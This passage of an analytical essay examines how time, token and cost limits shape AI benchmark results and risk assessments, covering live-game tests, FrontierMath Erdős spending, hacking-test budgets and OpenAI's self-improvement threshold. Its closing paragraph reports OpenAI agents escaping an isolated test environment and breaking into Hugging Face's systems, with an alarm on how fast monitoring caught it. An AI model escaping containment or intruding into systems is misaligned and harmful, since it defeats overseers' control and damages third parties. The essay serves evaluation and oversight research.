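ROAR also shows that adding to a system can help or hurt it depending on how fast the game runs. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini a memory and several rounds of reasoning before each action, which raised its median response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. With the game paused, the addition considerably improved Gemini's results on the cooperative level. At 250 milliseconds the gain was marginal, and at 40 milliseconds Gemini did better without the addition.

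Chen and colleagues handle time differently in System1-Arena, which has a live mode for Atari games, the shooting game Doom, simulated driving and a simulated drone. Before the test, they measure each model's median latency on an otherwise idle chip, then apply that delay to every decision the model makes. This makes the results repeatable and removes the queueing delays that caused so much variation for commercial services.

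A fixed median also hides rare long waits, and a single one can make a player that usually reacts in time lose a live game. RealtimeBench tested MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that Xiaomi sells for its speed, on Mario. Half of its responses took less than 0.9 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 13 seconds. System1-Arena's overall success rates combine live and paused environments, so they can't show whether time pressure changed the models' ranking.

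| Test | How it charges for time | What happens while the model decides | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeBench | Actual response time | The last control stays active | Jev overtook GPT-6.1-sol |
| HAZARD with converted time | Response time converted to frames | The agent stands still | Large changes |
| ROAR | Actual response time | The player does nothing | Same order on average, but not on the cooperative level |
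| System1-Arena, live mode | The model's median latency | The last action continues | Not visible in the combined scores |

The rules in the third column affect the scores more than they may seem to. In ROAR each action lasts one step, and the player then does nothing until the next response arrives. With a latency of 3.2 seconds, Gemini acted in about one of every 13 steps when steps lasted 250 milliseconds, but only one of every 81 when they lasted 40 milliseconds. Some of the extra loss with shorter steps may come from standing idle rather than from outdated decisions. Zheng and colleagues mention other possible rules, such as letting the agent continue its last action.

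VideoGameBench has ten games and comes in live and paused versions. According to Pan and colleagues, it counts elapsed time against the model using an ordinary clock, but its paused comparison is only partial and it has no faster settings. They also list Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which can advance its games by the number of tokens the model writes. A token-based clock, like a count of operations, doesn't account for the provider's hardware, so it can't show whether a particular service would keep up with the game.

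According to Chen and colleagues' summary, *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) found that choosing a model's size and numerical precision to suit the time available improved results in both a trading simulation and a fighting game. The largest model with the most precise arithmetic is therefore not always the best choice, even when it makes the best decisions.

### Doing the slow thinking in advance

The comparisons so far treat a model's latency as fixed. Pan and colleagues tested a way around it, which they call Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI). GPT-6.1-sol acts as a teacher between games, and Jev makes every decision during play. For each type of game, one round of teaching works as follows:

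1. Jev plays ten practice tasks with the live clock.
2. The teacher studies Jev's failures, goes back to saved moments in those games, and tries other actions with the clock paused or slowed.
3. The teacher drafts short written rules, Jev tries them at live speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev plays ten different tasks with the new rules and keeps them only if its average score rises.

One rule for Mario is to release the jump button before starting another jump. In Snake, Jev learned to keep an escape route open and not chase food into a dead end.

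After two rounds of teaching, Jev's average on the test tasks had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. The teaching cost about $24 in total, nearly all of it for GPT-6.1-sol. The gains depended on practice. One round left Jev at 13.08, slightly below where it started, when the teacher only read about the failures and wrote rules, but raised it to 19.35 when both teacher and student could practise. The versions with more kinds of practice also had more practice in total, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of each kind.

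The rules also helped models that had not helped write them. StartLux 4B rose from 12.22 to 25.05, although about four-fifths of that gain came from Temple. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse at Tetris and Temple.

The HAZARD experiments contain a similar result. Zheng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of GPT-5's planning, and its live score rose from 0.25 to 0.35. GPT-5 had scored 0.21 because it planned too slowly to act in time. In another design, a language model plans several rescues ahead, the agent starts on them immediately, and a second model checks the plan while the agent is moving. This design scored 0.44, and the agent waited 0.38 seconds per decision, excluding the background checking.

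A slow model can thus contribute to fast decisions if it does its reasoning beforehand. GPT-6.1-sol is nearly useless as a live player of these games, yet its reasoning almost doubled the score of a player that never had to wait for it. This weakens the inference that a model that takes 19 seconds to respond knows nothing useful for a task that allows one second. The inference still holds for situations nobody prepared for. All the gains in RealtimeBench were in types of game that the teacher had already practised, and Pan and colleagues did not test the rules on a new type.

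Preparation also complicates the budget view. Jev has half a second per move both before and after the lessons, so an evaluator who states only that limit leaves out $23 worth of reasoning by another model. With lessons and a live clock, Jev came close to the 28.3 it had scored without lessons when the clock was paused. It may have learned to allow for its own delay or simply become a better player. Running the taught Jev with the clock paused would help distinguish these explanations.

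### Slowing a machine down to test its strategy

Before language models played games, developers often had systems that were too fast rather than too slow. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, could have beaten people partly through quick reactions and rapid, precise commands. OpenAI therefore slowed OpenAI Five's reactions to roughly human speed, and DeepMind limited how often AlphaStar could act.

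Limiting reaction speed removes a fast player's advantage. Its purpose is similar to that of pausing the game so that a slow player isn't at a disadvantage. Both make the result depend more on which actions the player chooses and less on how quickly the player acts.

ROAR gives an example of speed making up for weak strategy. Wang and colleagues included a simple bot that follows fixed rules and responds almost instantly. On the cooperative level with the game paused, it scored 0.33, compared with 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 40 milliseconds, the bot scored 0.34 and Gemini 0.04. Anyone who saw only the live result might conclude that the bot understood the game better.

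These limits show that the developers wanted to measure strategy, but the limits don't settle whether speed is part of capability. A human champion's quick reactions count towards the title, and nobody asks the champion to slow down for a fair match. The limits also remove only part of a machine's physical advantage, since a system that reacts at human speed may still aim more accurately than a person and never get tired.

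### Driving, robotics and conversation

Games are a convenient substitute for the physical world because researchers can pause them, but the effect of latency depends heavily on the game. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on building and cooking tasks and on their own shooting game. At 40 milliseconds, its success rate fell only from 0.45 to 0.40 at building and stayed at 0.55 at cooking, but it fell from 0.70 to 0.05 in the shooting game. A wall or a pan of soup changes little in three seconds, whereas an opponent moves in that time. The action age therefore needs to be compared with how long a decision remains right.

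By that standard, driving in traffic is closer to the shooting game. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres in the time Jev takes to respond and more than 500 metres in the time GPT-6.1-sol takes. Planning a route is closer to the cooking task, and a slow model could do it while a fast controller handled the steering. The default action also matters more on a road than in a game. A car that keeps accelerating during a 19-second wait is dangerous, but one that slows to a stop may be safe. A test that always continues the last action could therefore overstate the harm from delay.

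The games probably understate the difficulty in other respects. RealtimeBench gives the models a written description of the situation, which leaves out the time a robot needs to process camera images and the mistakes it makes in doing so. Motors add another delay before an action takes effect. The kind of teaching that helped Jev would also be harder, because it relies on returning to a saved moment and trying again. A robot that has dropped a glass can't do that, although its developers could use a simulator if it were realistic enough. Wang and colleagues warn that their game cannot fully represent teams of robots, autonomous vehicles or work with people.

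In conversation, the other person usually waits for a reply, but not indefinitely, so the timing doesn't exactly match either a paused game or one that keeps running. After a few seconds of silence on the telephone, they may repeat the question, change the subject or hang up. Typed chat allows longer delays, and a moderate delay even improved some ratings in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. In Temple, taking longer to jump never makes an obstacle easier to avoid, so scores from these games are a poor guide to how much delay people will tolerate in conversation.

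## How limits on time and compute change scores and risk assessments

A live game limits how long a model has to decide. In most tests of mathematics, programming or hacking, the evaluator sets the limit, and readers often can't find out what it was. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of published scores, such as leaderboards and developers' own reports. Of these, 42 didn't state a token limit, 47 didn't state a limit on elapsed time, and 57 didn't state a cost limit. Their experiments at the AI Security Institute show how much such limits can change a score.

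### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, on five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks
- SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions

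They also reused results from two hacking tests, which were run on a partly different group of models. One has 71 short tasks in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden code. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

The token budgets ranged from 5 million per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. Models can't process that much text at once, so a summary replaced the earlier part whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer.

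To calculate what the larger budgets added, McFadyen and colleagues had to convert the usual limits into tokens. Terminal-Bench limits wall-clock time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of turns, from 50 to 250. For these two, the researchers counted the tokens their own runs had used when they reached the published limit. They averaged the counts for each model and took the median across models. They estimated that 3.3 hours was equivalent to 7.3 million tokens and 250 turns to 16 million.

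The table shows the average gain across the six models. The last column is calculated from the others, on the assumption that the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
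| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Extra tokens raised scores much more on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam than on Terminal-Bench, but the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold, while the one for Terminal-Bench grew by only about a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose more on Terminal-Bench than on Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate is rough because it comes from such a small increase, but the shape of the curves supports it, since all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the 10-million-token limit. The small gain is therefore weak evidence of what they would score with 100 million tokens. On HealthBench, scores barely moved even though the budget grew 625-fold.

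The gain on Terminal-Bench also depends on the baseline. McFadyen and colleagues measured it from the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but at least half of the tasks have a limit of 15 minutes or less. A 10-minute limit corresponds to only about 930,000 tokens. The gain over most tasks' normal budgets was probably larger than 1.3 points.

The number of tokens that fit within a time limit also depends on the speed of the service. Using 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours means processing about 600 a second, including the text the model reads. If everything had run twice as fast, the same time limit would have allowed nearly 15 million tokens, more than the study permitted.

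The gain varies widely between models, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam the spread is almost as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each was worth 8.3 points and the average gain equals between one and two problems. These problems are public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

### Harder tasks and more reliable success

Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. This could be because they solved tasks that older models couldn't, solved the same tasks with fewer tokens, or succeeded more often on tasks that both could solve. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts.

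They compared the three on six benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Newer models had greater reach on all six and were more reliable on all except HealthBench. These models used fewer tokens per success on four benchmarks but did not clearly improve on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

A score can rise without any gain in efficiency. Suppose an older model can solve 40 of 100 tasks and succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts at those tasks, for an average score of 24. A newer model can solve 60 of the tasks and succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at them, for an average score of 48. The score doubles even if each success takes as many tokens as before.

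This comparison could be unfair to newer models, since they solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the efficiency analysis using only tasks that every model had solved, and found the same overall pattern. On these benchmarks, timing models on tasks they can already do would miss much of the progress between generations.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the token budget grew, while the newer ones generally kept improving. A test limited to a small budget would have understated the difference between the older and newer models.

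### Credit for the best of many answers

In the study's curves, an attempt counts as successful if any of its answers is correct, so a model that submits the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one still gets full credit. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

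On Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose by 25.2 points from the first answer to the best when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. The smaller gain is more realistic for expert questions, because people asking them in real life usually have no answer key. But programmers often have tests that show whether their code works, and attackers can usually tell whether a break-in succeeded. Large gains from repeated attempts are therefore more plausible for hacking than for medical or legal advice.

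McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each used a tenth of the tokens. At the full budget, making ten attempts instead of one raised the share of solved questions from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66 to 72 percent on Terminal-Bench. If the ten attempts ran in parallel, the wait would also be about a tenth as long.

On some benchmarks, several short attempts in parallel beat one long attempt only when the total budget is large. Ten short attempts overtook one long attempt at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. With 1 million tokens for FrontierMath, each short attempt would have 100,000, too few to make much progress. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one, even at the full budget. Whether to use serial or parallel compute thus depends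 on the task, the model and the size of the budget. The comparison counts a question as solved if any of the ten attempts is right, so a real user would need a way to recognise the correct one.

The researchers produced these curves using one simple agent program for all the models. More elicitation, meaning effort to bring out a model's best performance, might raise the scores, so the curves are not upper limits.

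### A limit of $300 per problem

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) describes a mathematics test with explicit limits on time and spending. The test consists of 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected for their importance and difficulty. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used, and may spend up to $300 and 72 hours. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

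The 72-hour time limit hardly mattered for Astra, because all its failed attempts ended when they used up the $300 budget. Its two successful attempts cost $218 over 15 hours and $247 over 16 hours, or about $15 an hour. At that rate, an attempt would spend $300 in about 20 hours, and 72 hours of work would cost more than $1,000.

The spending limit was also hard to enforce. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 therefore ran until they had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and disallowed a third solution, which had cost $405. They acknowledge that Astra might have worked differently if the software had shown it the correct remaining budget.

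Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, including the original run, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
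| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300. Every success on the other three cost at least $300, so attempts at the official limit, however many, probably wouldn't have made them look easy. With a limit of $100, Astra would have kept only two of its six successes on problem 74 and none on problem 126. With a limit of $650, it would have solved each of the five problems at least once.

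The additional solutions were much more expensive. At $300 per attempt, the official run would have cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost roughly $67,000 each. Another 172 attempts at 56 problems produced no solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", but they say that these attempts were not systematic and that no one has yet studied the relationship properly.

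Part of each budget pays for translating a proof into Lean, which can be harder than finding the proof. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a result missing from Lean's library. A model could therefore find a correct argument and run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

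Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The list includes solutions found without AI and doesn't give the cost of OpenAI's proofs, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from higher spending. Even so, the new proofs showed within two months that Astra's September score of 3 percent was not the limit of what AI could do.

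### What each end of the curve shows about risk

Someone assessing a model's risk wants to know who could use it to cause serious harm. McFadyen and colleagues recommend looking at both ends of the inference scaling curve. Scores at large budgets show what a well-funded group could achieve, and scores at small budgets show what people with little money could.

The two hacking tests show why a single token budget isn't enough. On the 71 short tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their maximum scores are unknown. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of completing the attack, which suggests that more tokens would not have helped it much in that setup. Claude Mythos Preview also stopped improving, but only after completing most of the steps on average.

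A low score at a small budget doesn't always mean an attack is expensive. Suppose a model completes an attack in 5 percent of attempts that cost $50 each, and in 60 percent of attempts that cost $5,000 each. An attacker would spend an average of $1,000 to succeed with the $50 attempts, and about $8,300 with the $5,000 attempts. This assumes each attempt has the same chance of success and failures do no harm to the attacker. Against a real target, the $50 attempts would fail 19 times on average before succeeding, which could alert the defenders, so the more reliable method might be worth the extra money.

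Expensive successes can also give early warning of attacks that more people may be able to afford later. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 5-fold a year for science questions. At that rate, the $5,000 attempt would cost $200 after two years. Their study did not cover hacking, so this is only an illustration.

A common objection is that tests with very large budgets exaggerate the present danger. If a model needs $200,000 and hundreds of attempts to complete an attack, an ordinary criminal won't use it. A government could afford it but might be able to hire human experts to do the same work for less. The model adds to the danger only if it makes the attack cheaper, faster or more likely to succeed than the alternatives.

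The objection is right about how to interpret an expensive success. It would be misleading to report that a model "can" carry out an attack without saying what the attempts cost, how many failed and whether the model received feedback. But testing only at small budgets would hide information that risk assessors need. A large token budget can also cost less than it sounds. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the 100 million tokens allowed on The Last Ones would cost $500, which many criminals could afford.

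A large testing budget can also strengthen the case that a model is safe. If a model fails at a dangerous task even after an evaluator has spent a lot of money and tried several methods, the developer has more reason to think that users will fail too.

### Thresholds based on speed

For some risks, the speed of progress is part of the danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the capability levels at which the company requires stronger safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High level could worsen existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release.

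*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two ways to meet the framework's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The first is a research agent that outperforms the best human scientists. The second is a model that causes a generation of improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustains this for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

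This version of the framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the company applied this version to GPT-6 Astra in September.

Rapid progress is dangerous because the people who test and supervise models may not keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI could help find better ways to train models as early as 2027, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Development might then outpace the methods for understanding and overseeing models' behaviour. If outside experts need ten weeks to assess a model and a new generation arrives every four weeks, the developer will have replaced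 each model by the time they finish assessing it.

The threshold measures how fast a company's research advances, which is different from how fast a model responds. A model that takes a week to answer could still speed up research a great deal if it found an idea that would have taken people a year. Instant answers may make little difference if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

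Amdahl's law shows how demanding a fivefold acceleration is. If AI can't speed up 30 percent of the research process, the whole process can become at most 3.3 times as fast. If it can't speed up 10 percent, the other 90 percent must become nine times as fast to reach the fivefold threshold. Doubling the speed of research would require that 90 percent to become 2.25 times as fast.

It would also be hard to tell when a company had crossed the threshold. The LessWrong post objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how long "several months" is. Showing that a model caused the acceleration would be difficult too. Exame reports that Pachocki attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. A company could therefore shorten the time between generations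 by buying more chips, even if its models contributed little to the research.

The same post argues that both conditions would trigger too late. At one generation every four weeks, the company would have produced about three generations after three months, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. Requiring several months of evidence makes a measure less likely to react to a brief burst of progress, but it gives the company less time to respond.

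The post proposes stopping development when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. The threshold would depend on how long the tasks take people, so even a slow model could cross it. An evaluator would still have to decide how many tokens to allow, because the horizon can depend on that limit.

Pachocki has suggested a common limit on capability that developers would agree not to exceed until they can monitor their models better. One measure he proposes is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed set of text. Perplexity doesn't depend on a time or token budget for answering, because the model doesn't have to solve anything. But as Exame points out, later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured before that training. Extra inference compute can do the same, so two models with equal perplexity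 could pose very different risks.

### The race to fix software flaws

Speed matters differently when attackers and defenders work against each other. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's Critical threshold for hacking as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. As described, the threshold has no speed requirement, so a model that needed a month to find each flaw could meet it. This is reasonable for flaws that nobody else has noticed, because the attacker can wait.

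Once a flaw becomes public, defenders have to install a fix before attackers learn to exploit the flaw. Suppose the attackers need 120 hours to develop a working attack. The software company needs 8 hours to write a fix, and its customers need another 64 to test and install it. The customers are safe after 72 hours, two days before the attack is ready.

Now suppose AI makes both the attackers and the company's programmers ten times as fast. The attack is ready after 12 hours and the fix after 0.8, but installing the fix still takes 64 hours because customers have to test it and restart their machines. Customers are therefore protected after about 65 hours, 53 hours after the attack is ready. The speedup helps the attackers more because it shortens all of their work but only a small part of the defenders'. If customers could automate installation and finish it in 10 hours, they would be protected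 after about 11 hours, before the attack was ready.

A slow model would be useless to the attackers in this race but could help the defenders. The company could run it for weeks before releasing the software and fix the flaws it found before any attacker knew about them. Whether latency matters therefore depends on who is using the model and when they start.

Delay also affects whether people can stop an AI system that is already causing harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with improved monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached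 Hugging Face. If the agents had reached Hugging Face in only 20 minutes, the same alarm would have come too late to prevent the break-in.
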